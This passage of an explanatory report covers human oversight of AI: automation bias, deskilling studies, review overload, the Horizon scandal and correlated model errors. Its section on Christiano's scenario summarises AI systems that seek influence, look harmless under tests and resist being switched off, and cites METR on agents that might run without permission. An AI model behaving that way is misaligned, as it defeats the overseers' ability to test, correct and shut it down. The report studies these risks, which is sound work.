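Professionals make the same mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 scans. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still dropped from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong. Where an AI system exceeds human knowledge, even the most senior staff may be little better at catching errors than the inexperienced radiologists were.

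People can overrely on a system without trusting it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behavior rather than a feeling. An economist who privately doubts a model may still approve its forecast because the deadline is tonight. Ibrahim and colleagues also used AI models to classify 1,339 reported AI incidents from 2015 to 2025. The number involving overreliance rose as AI spread, but reported incidents of all kinds rose too, so the increase does not show that people have become more careless.

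Checking also becomes less rewarding as a system improves. Suppose that 4 of the 4,000 lines in the ministry's forecast are wrong, and the economists check 400 lines chosen at random. Even if they recognise every error they see, they will find nothing in about two quarters out of three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.66). After several such quarters, an economist might reasonably decide to check fewer lines. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls the result "calibration debt", a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance is justified. Each satisfactory use can increase reliance, while serious failures may be too rare to correct it. Kasneci and Kasneci offer this as a hypothesis and have not measured it.

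### Loss of skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how automation in industrial plants and aircraft makes the people supervising it less able to take over. Designers automate a job because they consider people slow and unreliable, but they still rely on people to watch the machine and step in when it fails. Skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching will be out of practice when they have to step in. The situation is also likely to be unusually difficult, since the machine could not handle it.

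Bainbridge noticed that the problem could stay hidden for a generation. The first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand and still remember what they learned then, but their successors will never have done the job. She also doubted that anyone can watch closely for long when almost nothing happens. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in staff training.

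*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies her argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task on their own. It reviews research that links heavy use of AI to weaker critical thinking and less vigilance. But much of this research relies on surveys or short experiments, so it provides little evidence of how heavy use affects experienced professionals over several years.

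The best-known evidence on experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish clinics, all of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. They switched it on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% among patients examined without AI (145 of 648).

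This observational study compared two periods, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. The two clinics with the highest detection rates beforehand had the biggest falls, which would happen if those high rates had been partly luck. The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but this adjustment did not account for workload.

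Another reason for caution is that with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had it. AI usually raises detection, so something else about those months may have lowered it in all examinations, with or without AI, or the doctors may have become less attentive in general. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI. That would fit the timing, since three months is a short time for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience to lose a skill. It would also mean that the effect was closer to automation bias and might wear off quickly.

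A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other study with direct evidence on whether clinicians lose skill. A Norwegian trial has since pointed the other way. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Mori also worked on the Polish study. This time the measure was how often doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm:

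| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more while they had AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that these doctors did about as well afterwards as at the start. Neither group clearly lost skill, but the trial had so few doctors that it could have missed a loss. Its results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. The measure also leaves out growths under 5 mm, and *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that AI helps most with very small ones. The two studies together do not settle whether experienced doctors lose skill.

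The evidence is stronger that AI can stop people from gaining a skill in the first place. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 programmers who had never used a particular programming library (a set of ready-made code). Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the group with AI scored 50% on average and the group without it scored 67%. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In an early pilot, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway.

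The widest gap was on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a supervisor of AI most needs. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more about this because it ran into more errors and had to fix them. How people used the assistant also seems to have mattered. Twelve people mostly had it write or repair their code, and they scored below 40% on average. Another twelve asked it about concepts or used it to understand the code, and the average for each of these approaches was at least 65%, close to that of the group without AI. But people chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may already have been more interested in learning.

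The quiz covered one library and came minutes after the tasks, so the trial did not measure how much participants would know a year later. If the effect lasts, the harm may take years to appear. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) points out that AI is best at the routine jobs that junior programmers used to learn from. A junior whose learning suffered in 2025 would not be expected to do senior work until 2030 to 2035. By then, a company could have few people able to review its code and no quick way to train more. The ministry would face the same delay if its new economists never built a forecast themselves.

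Some effects of relying on AI can disappear quickly. Italy temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, and Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) used the ban as a natural experiment with data on 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers share code. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code without ChatGPT, while experienced programmers became slightly slower at routine tasks. The less experienced programmers evidently still had skills they had not been using.

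Ibrahim and colleagues argue that losing skills to language models matters more than becoming slower at mental arithmetic because of calculators, which few people mind. Their reason is that calculators are very reliable and replace one narrow skill, whereas language models still make mistakes and people use them for reasoning and judgement in general. An economist can still do the job without being able to invert a matrix by hand, but not without being able to tell when a forecast assumes an impossible level of employment.

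### Too much to read

Even skilled, careful reviewers can have too much to review. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before any of it becomes too advanced for experts to understand.

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of this in code review. Before a change to a program takes effect, another programmer usually reads it and may comment on particular lines. The study covered the public code of 224 organisations that develop AI. In early 2024, human reviewers wrote about four comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate was 1.4 for changes with traceable AI involvement (36% of the early-2024 rate) and 1.8 for other changes (46%). New projects joining the sample do not explain the fall, since the figures for projects active throughout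 were 36% and 52%.

The share of changes that received any human review hardly moved. For changes with no sign of AI, it was about 78% in early 2024 and 79% in June 2026, compared with 71% for those with signs of AI. A manager who counted only completed reviews would have noticed little change.

Reviewers do not seem to have become lazier. Their comments rose from roughly 18,000 a month in early 2024 to 37,000 in June 2026, but the code they reviewed grew faster, from about 4.5 million lines a month to 21 million. The comment totals are estimated by multiplying comment rates by the amount of code reviewed, and they leave out accounts that submit changes in bulk. Both increases are partly due to the sample including more projects by 2026. The median regular contributor also submitted almost three times as much code per quarter in mid-2026 as in early 2024.

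Comments are only a proxy for attention. A reviewer can read every line of a good change and have nothing to add, or leave ten comments about spacing without understanding the code. Automated reviewers may now catch small mistakes that people used to point out. The line counts include generated files and files copied from elsewhere, which nobody would normally read closely. Many AI tools also leave no trace, so AI must have written some of the changes that show no sign of it. Bodkin and colleagues accept that the comment rate, whether falling or steady, does not prove how well reviewers understand the code. Still, they cite earlier research in which participation in code review predicted the number of defects found after release, so the decline is worth taking seriously.

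Some people inside AI companies describe the same change. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Public code may differ from these companies' private code, but their reviewers are probably under at least as much pressure.

Asking for human approval more often can make matters worse. Many AI agents request permission before they act. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who get repeated requests stop paying attention to what they are approving. If the ministry's model asked an economist to confirm each of its 4,000 lines, the economist would probably check very little, even though the ministry would have a record of 4,000 approvals.

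### Rules that assume the machine is right

An institution's rules can make errors hard to catch even when somebody has noticed them. One British example involved ordinary accounting software, Fujitsu's Horizon, which the Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. Sub-postmasters, who ran many of the branches as independent businesses, began to see shortfalls they could not explain. The Post Office demanded that they make up the money and prosecuted many of them. By 2015, courts had convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases involving Horizon.

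English law had recently made computer evidence easier to use. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal court had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended abolishing this requirement, and Parliament repealed it in 1999. Courts then presumed that a computer had been working correctly unless there was evidence otherwise.

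In theory, defendants could challenge the presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled the records they needed to do so. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went on trial in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more of Horizon's data. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

Presuming that a system is right can do a lot of harm even when the presumption is nearly always true. If 12,000 branches each closed their accounts once a month, and a fault created a false shortfall in one account out of 10,000, the system would be right 99.99% of the time and still produce about 14 false shortfalls a year. If real thefts were equally common, half of the people accused would be innocent. Courts see only the accounts that show a shortfall, so they can learn little about the case in front of them from the system's overall reliability.

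A civil case by 555 claimants finally brought the faults into the open. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption.

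Horizon was within human understanding. Fujitsu's engineers kept a log of known errors, and an independent expert with full access could have found many of the faults. A court would have a harder time with an AI model, because even its supplier may be unable to say why the model produced a particular figure. A defendant required to identify the fault would then have an almost impossible task.

### The Minab school strike

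The US and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek reported in November, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the role of AI is still in dispute. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

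Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June, Dario Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*).

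These accounts could all be partly true. If the target list was out of date, the software may have worked as designed and still passed on a fatal mistake. A person may also have approved the strike without the time or information to question it. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. With 50 teams working around the clock, each would have had about 72 minutes per target, and with five teams, about seven minutes. Without knowing how many people reviewed the Minab target, what they saw and who received the warnings, nobody outside the investigation can say whether over-reliance on AI was a cause.

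### When people and AI do better together

People sometimes catch an AI's errors, and the two together can then do better than either alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that combinations tended to gain when people alone were better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. On average, they did worse than whichever was better alone. When identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time and AI alone 73%, but people using AI reached 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%.

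That is discouraging for institutions whose AI systems know more than their staff, because people who know less than the system often cannot tell which of its answers to overrule. But *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes raising average accuracy from two less demanding reasons to keep people involved, which are to notice particular errors and to take over when the system fails. The ministry's economists might make the average forecast slightly worse by adjusting it and still be worth employing if they stop one absurd forecast from reaching parliament.

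AI can also improve on what people do alone, even if it needs little help from them. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. They suggest the true benefit may be smaller, because doctors in these trials might have performed worse than usual when the AI was off. The Norwegian results give some reason to doubt that explanation.

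Working conditions also matter. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. A ministry could name an economist who must defend each part of the forecast. But accountability helps only if that person has the time, skill and information to check. The Post Office held sub-postmasters fully accountable for Horizon's figures even though they had no way to find out where the figures came from.

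## How one error or outage spreads across institutions

If a finance ministry's economists miss an error made by its AI model, the ministry publishes one wrong forecast. The damage is greater if the central bank and the country's largest lenders rely on the same model. They may all make the same error at once, and none of them will be able to correct the others.

The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a June 2026 discussion of how errors and outages can spread, held by a group of bankers, technologists and academics who meet UK regulators to discuss AI. If a supplier fails, disruption could spread within minutes. Errors that many firms share could build up gradually and might become apparent only when someone compares the firms. These were the members' own views, not the Bank's.

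### Fast contagion

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its protective software. The update made the software look for a 21st piece of input when there were only 20, and the computers crashed. A fault in CrowdStrike's automatic checker had let the update through. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had crashed by then. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time. At 15 minutes each, repairing all 8.5 million this way would take about two million hours.

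Fewer than 1% of the world's Windows computers crashed, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks, which buy this kind of security software because an attack would be especially damaging. Each institution was sensible to buy well-regarded software and accept updates quickly, but in doing so they all gave the same company the ability to stop their computers.

AI services also share suppliers. On 18 November 2025, a database change at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, doubled the size of a file that its bot-detection system reads. The file was too big for the software, which failed across Cloudflare's network. For about three hours, many people could not reach ChatGPT or Claude. Although rival companies run the two services, a ministry that kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both. A month earlier, a fault in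 Amazon's cloud service had disrupted Lloyds Bank and the website of the UK tax authority.

AI may make such failures more common even when companies use it for defence. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes how new models find software flaws much faster than people did. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, around 20 times its normal rate. Each fix removes a weakness, but the change can also go wrong. If one update in 100,000 causes a serious outage, a supplier should expect one such outage a century if it issues 1,000 updates a year, or one every five years if it issues 20,000.

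In all three of its scenarios, the Bank expects faster patching to cause more errors and a higher risk of disruption. In the middle scenario, large financial firms defend themselves well but are still harmed, because attackers break into a supplier that many of them share, or the supplier shuts down as a precaution. The Bank is concerned here about smaller suppliers as well as well-known ones. It also notes that firms could come to rely on a handful of AI companies to find and fix their weaknesses, which would add another shared point of failure. It wants to bring the UK's regime for critical outside suppliers into operation.

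Institutions may have few alternatives to switch to. Consortium members surveyed their professional contacts and concluded that firms' choices were most limited for AI models and the computing power behind them. The survey was informal, but its conclusion fits what is publicly known about how few companies build leading models.

### Slow contagion

Everyone notices when a supplier goes down. A shared error can last for years because, to each institution, it looks like bad luck.

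Suppose 50 banks use similar AI models to assess loans to small hotels, and all the models put the risk of default at 3% when it is really 5%. If each bank has 40 of these loans, it expects 1.2 defaults and gets two on average. Two defaults would not be alarming, since a bank would see at least that many about a third of the time even if the 3% figure were right. But a regulator that pooled all 2,000 loans would see about 100 defaults instead of 60. If the hotels fail independently of each other, a gap that large would almost never occur by chance.

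The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warns that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks, misprice credit and lend to the wrong borrowers. Some households or businesses might also lose access to a service. In a 2024 survey, about half of responding financial firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used. A bank in that position is unlikely to know whether its model shares a weakness with a competitor's.

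### Why a better tool can make the total worse

Choosing the most accurate model available can backfire when it leads to a monoculture, in which many institutions rely on the same model or on models that behave alike. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) summarises the result by saying that a shared scoring rule may look best to each decision-maker and still do worse for everyone together than independent evaluators who make more random mistakes.

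Suppose the finance ministry and the central bank each want to hire a forecaster, and one of the three applicants is much better than the other two. The institutions choose in random order, and whoever goes second picks from the remaining two. Each can rank the applicants with its own interview panel or with an AI tool that both can buy.

| Where the ranking puts the best applicant | Own panel | AI tool |
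|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 55% |
| Second | 30% | 26% |
| Third | 20% | 19% |

The tool is better than either panel. But if both institutions use it, one of them hires the best applicant 81% of the time, compared with 82.5% if both use their panels.

With the shared tool, the first institution takes the tool's first choice and the second takes its second, so the chance that one of them gets the best applicant is 55% + 26% = 81%. With separate panels, the first institution gets the best applicant half the time. When it fails, the second institution's panel can make up for the mistake, because it ranks the best applicant above the one remaining rival 65% of the time. The chance that one of them gets the best applicant is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 82.5%, slightly higher than with the shared tool, even though the panels make more mistakes.

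Neither institution has a reason to go back to its panel on its own. When both use panels, each has a 41% chance of hiring the best applicant, and either can raise its chance to 44.5% by buying the tool first. Once both have bought it, each has a 40.5% chance, and an institution that gave it up alone would fall to just under 40%. Both would gain by giving it up together, but they would have to agree to do so.

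The loss here is small, and a much more accurate tool would have made up for it. If the tool ranked the best applicant first 70% of the time and second 20% of the time, sharing it would easily beat using the panels. The result shows that monoculture can be harmful, but whether it is depends on how much accuracy the users gain and how much variety they lose.

Cohen and colleagues study how to restore some of the variety, and the right method depends on where the shared error comes from. If random variation in training causes the error, training several models on the same data can help, because some of them will probably get the case right. If the data causes it, training more models on the same data helps little. Suppose one business in 1,000 is of an unusual but creditworthy type. A set of 1,000 past loans has about a 37% chance of containing no such business, and then every model trained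 on it may reject these businesses. With 5,000 independent records, the chance falls to about 0.7%. Banks that buy different models could still wrongly reject the same businesses if all the suppliers had licensed the same credit records.

### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models trained separately by different companies make different mistakes. They used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer.

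Kim and colleagues measured how often two AI models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so choosing among them at random would produce agreement a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten answers per question, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. But a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

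More accurate models made more similar errors, even after accounting for company and design. This makes a second opinion less useful, because institutions will naturally seek it from the best models.

Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used an AI model picked at random from a set of different models, around 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, in which case 20 careful human recruiters would have turned many of them down too. The paper also cites Peng and Garg's argument that monoculture can help applicants on average, because those the shared model ranks highly get several offers and can choose between them.

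### The effective number of advisers

There is a standard formula for calculating how much a second or a tenth opinion is worth when the advisers tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose N advisers each estimate the same quantity. Each adviser's error averages zero over many questions and has variance s² (the average squared size of the error), and r is the average correlation between two advisers' errors. The ministry takes the average of their estimates. To find the variance of its error, add up the N variances and the N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to rs², and divide by N². The result is

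s² × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N.

If the ministry had n fully independent advisers instead, the variance would be s²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of independent advisers:

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

| Correlation of errors (r) | 3 advisers are worth | 10 advisers are worth | The most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
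| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.68 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The last column is 1/r, which the formula approaches as N grows. A thousand advisers with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured r for small AI models that anyone can download. In a prediction market, traders bet on an outcome, and the price is the crowd's estimate of its probability. These markets work well when the traders' mistakes cancel out. The team gave each AI trader $100 to bet on which of two answers to a question was true.

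When they ran copies of the same model separately, the copies' errors had an average correlation of 0.679 across four model families. Ten copies were therefore worth

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.679) ≈ 1.4

independent forecasters. Inside the market, where the study used only one of these models, the correlation was about the same, at 0.696. A market of ten copies picked the right answer 67.6% of the time and a single copy working alone did so 70.2% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. A market of forty copies did no better. Errors of models from different families had a correlation of about 0.4, which makes ten advisers worth 2.2. Choosing different models therefore helped more than adding copies, but it left most of the problem in place.

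Some of the similarity seems to come from preference optimisation, a late stage of training that pushes a model towards the kind of answer that human or automated raters prefer. Begin and colleagues compared the same model before and after this stage. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%, so its developer had a good reason to do the training even though it made copies of the model less useful as checks on each other.

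The figure of 1.4 can't be applied directly to the leading models of late 2026. The models tested were much smaller, and the questions came from a test built around common misconceptions, which would tend to make models get the same questions wrong.

### Shared mistakes or hard questions?

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested larger models on real forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini each gave probabilities for 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so together the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

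Even this may be too generous, because the formula assumes that errors average out to zero. All three models overestimated the probability of events, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and a correlation does not pick up a constant bias. If every model the ministry consults overestimates growth by half a point, the average of their forecasts will also be half a point too high, even if r is zero.

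In another respect, 0.77 exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro calculates an error by subtracting the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) from the forecast. Every forecaster faces the same outcomes, so an event nobody could have foreseen produces a large error for all of them. Two people who said roughly 50% to every question would have almost perfectly correlated errors, even if the only fault they shared was ignorance. Spiro notes that human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research and may not be directly comparable.

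Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, turn this sort of doubt into a general objection. If two models each score 80% on a test of 100 questions and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on about four questions. But suppose 60 of the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model has an independent 50% chance of being right on each of the other 40. Each model still scores 80% on average, but both will be wrong on about ten questions. They share more mistakes than the first calculation predicts, even though one model's mistake on a given question doesn't make the other's more likely.

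Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used, adjusting for question difficulty, including how tempting each wrong answer was. The apparent similarity between models mostly shrank, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative. Nikhil Garg worked on both papers, and Raghavan worked on the original monoculture result, so the objection comes from people who take the problem seriously.

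But the new method can also hide a real monoculture, because it estimates how hard a question is from how many models get it wrong. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess similarity, although the models probably have a lot in common. The method had treated the models' shared mistakes as evidence that the questions were hard. The excess similarity appeared as the researchers added models from other companies. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement, and conclude that they cannot tell which explanation is right for the first leaderboard.

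If two models are wrong on the same cases, their agreement is weak evidence, whether the cause is a hard question or a shared fault. The cause matters more when an institution decides how to respond. If the question is hard for everyone, a new supplier will not help, and the ministry should widen the margin of error on its forecast. If the models have learned the same mistake, an adviser with different training, possibly a person, might catch it.

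In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to choose such an adviser in advance. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and ran pairs of answers through a file-compression program. If two texts share patterns, the program can store them together in less space than it needs to store them separately. They then checked which pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. Their baseline accounted for tempting wrong answers, which meets part of Jo and colleagues' objection, although they too had to estimate that baseline from the other models in the sample.

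Models whose writing had less structure in common shared fewer mistakes. The excess agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar. Similarity in the meaning of the answers predicted almost nothing. The relationship with structure was modest, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after allowing for meaning and ability, but it ran in the same direction on all ten tests. Because the method does not need an answer key, a ministry could use it to compare two models on subjects where nobody in the ministry knows the right answers. However, Tieman and Markou could confirm that the method works only by using tests with known answers.

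There is little evidence yet that errors shared by AI models spread to skilled human forecasters. Spiro looked at 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. People's forecasts then moved toward the models' answers, but no more than would be expected from people learning what was going to happen. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated. Metaculus users were also much more accurate than the models, so they had less reason to defer to the models than a ministry that has lost its own forecasters would have.

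Shared errors could also weaken the research meant to make AI safe. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warns that work by AI agents may contain more correlated mistakes than human work, because the agents share training and are sometimes copies of the same model. Someone who combined many such results could become far too confident that a system was safe.

### A failure from which society could not recover

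The hotel loans would cost the banks money, but the banks would still be able to correct their models. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano describes a "correlated automation failure", in which many AI systems fail together and people cannot put things right afterwards. The argument has six main steps:

1. Developers train AI by trying out an enormous number of ways of behaving and keeping those that score well.
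2. Some of the resulting systems may seek influence. These would score well too, since doing good work is an effective way to gain influence.
3. Tests may not weed them out, because a system that seeks influence has a reason to appear harmless.
4. The systems are useful, so institutions give them more and more of the work. People fix the small failures, and there may never be a medium-sized one that shocks them into changing course.
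5. Eventually society could not recover if many systems failed at once. From then on, a system that seeks influence may gain more from a catastrophe than from continuing to behave well.
6. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack makes a few systems fail. Their failure creates conditions that other systems never met in training, so these fail too, and frightened people make matters worse.

The sixth step could happen without the second, because ordinary software also fails in unfamiliar conditions, and one failure can set off another. Christiano's version is much worse because people would be left with capable systems that resist being switched off, whereas engineers can restart a power grid after a blackout. Christiano considers it very plausible that training would produce such systems by default but does not know how often. In the comments on the post, he added that he expected people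 to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected there that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose, and so would have reasons to prevent a catastrophe and keep each other in check. Ngo compared the scenario to every world leader launching a coup at the same moment. Society might not recover from that, but it is very unlikely unless the leaders can coordinate. Wei Dai replied that coordination might not be necessary. In China's warlord era, many military commanders seized power without a common plan as central authority broke down.

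Copies of one AI model could fail together without communicating if they react to the same crisis in the same way. Evan Hubinger argues in *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020) that if advanced AI systems are all built in much the same way, whether the first one has the goals its developers intended will largely determine whether later ones do. That similarity would be reassuring if the first system had the intended goals.

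Tobias Baumann questioned how much of this is new, since people, companies and other organisations also seek influence and society can usually keep them within limits. This is fair as long as those who enforce the limits understand what they are supervising, which becomes less likely as the verification gap grows. Another commenter complained that the post is too vague about which systems would have to fail. It matters greatly whether they run advertising, hospitals or the army, and Christiano does not say where recovery becomes impossible.

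Current AI systems probably could not sustain such a failure. In May 2026, METR, a research group that tests AI models, judged that AI agents inside leading companies plausibly had the means to start running without permission, but not robustly. The Bank of England's July report cites this finding and adds that these limits may not last, since models have improved faster than many experts expected.

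Institutions can do the most about the fifth step. Whether they could carry on without their AI systems depends on what they have kept and practised, and they can check this without settling whether any system seeks influence. Christiano warns that a large-scale effort to reduce dependence on fragile machines might be very expensive.

### What financial regulators can see

Regulators know most about fast contagion, because outages are public and firms can list their suppliers, although the suppliers' own suppliers are harder to trace. Regulators also have some idea of what firms use AI for. According to the Bank of England, trading firms use more autonomous forms of AI mainly for research, coding help, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks, and do not yet use them for fully autonomous trading.

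That could change if AI does better than older models in tests. Firms might then let it decide what to buy and sell, and similar models could react to bad news by selling the same assets at the same time. Each sale would push prices down further and give the other models another reason to sell. Whether regulators have the information to notice such collective behaviour and the means to contain it is, for the Bank, an open question. Its staff are studying AI agents that trade and make payments. The Bank is also working with the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, on Project Logos, which will let central banks watch AI models manage investments in a simulated market. The simulation may show how the models tend to behave, but not how many real firms depend on similar ones.

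Customers could also start a chain reaction. Members of the consortium pointed out that widely used AI tools might change people's behavior on a large scale. For example, if millions of savers had agents that moved their money to the safest bank, one worrying news story could cause a bank run before any person had read it. Members suggested that agents this powerful would need strong controls, including a way to stop them.

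Slow contagion is much harder for regulators to see, because they mostly examine firms one at a time. The consortium suggested that regulators ask whether the wider system can observe, test and contain the behaviour of AI, as well as whether each firm can use it safely. Members called for more standard reports of AI incidents and for firms to report their models' outputs voluntarily. They also favoured simulating crises over trying to predict a particular one.

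Regulators could send the same 1,000 invented loan applications to every large bank and compare the answers. If nearly all the banks turned down the same 200 applicants, the regulators would know that the banks' models behave alike. To find out whether the models were wrong, they would need repayment records from real loans to similar borrowers, and there may be very few of these if every bank has been turning such borrowers away.

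## Checking an answer you could not have produced

People can check some answers directly, without waiting to see, for example, whether a loan is repaid. Someone who could never solve a hard sudoku can confirm in a minute that a finished grid follows the rules. An institution that gets answers like this from an AI system can catch errors without knowing as much as the system does.

The Jacobian conjecture is an extreme example from mathematics. It concerns rules that move every point in space to a new point, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a rule stretches or squashes space around each point. According to the conjecture, if this number is the same everywhere and isn't zero, another rule of the same kind can always send every point back to where it started. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With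 One Tiny Formula* reports that several mathematicians claimed to have proved this, and that others found subtle errors in every proof.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, put the problem to the company's model Claude Fable 5, which found a counterexample. NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* (2026) reproduces the formula. It moves the point (x, y, z) to a point with these three coordinates:

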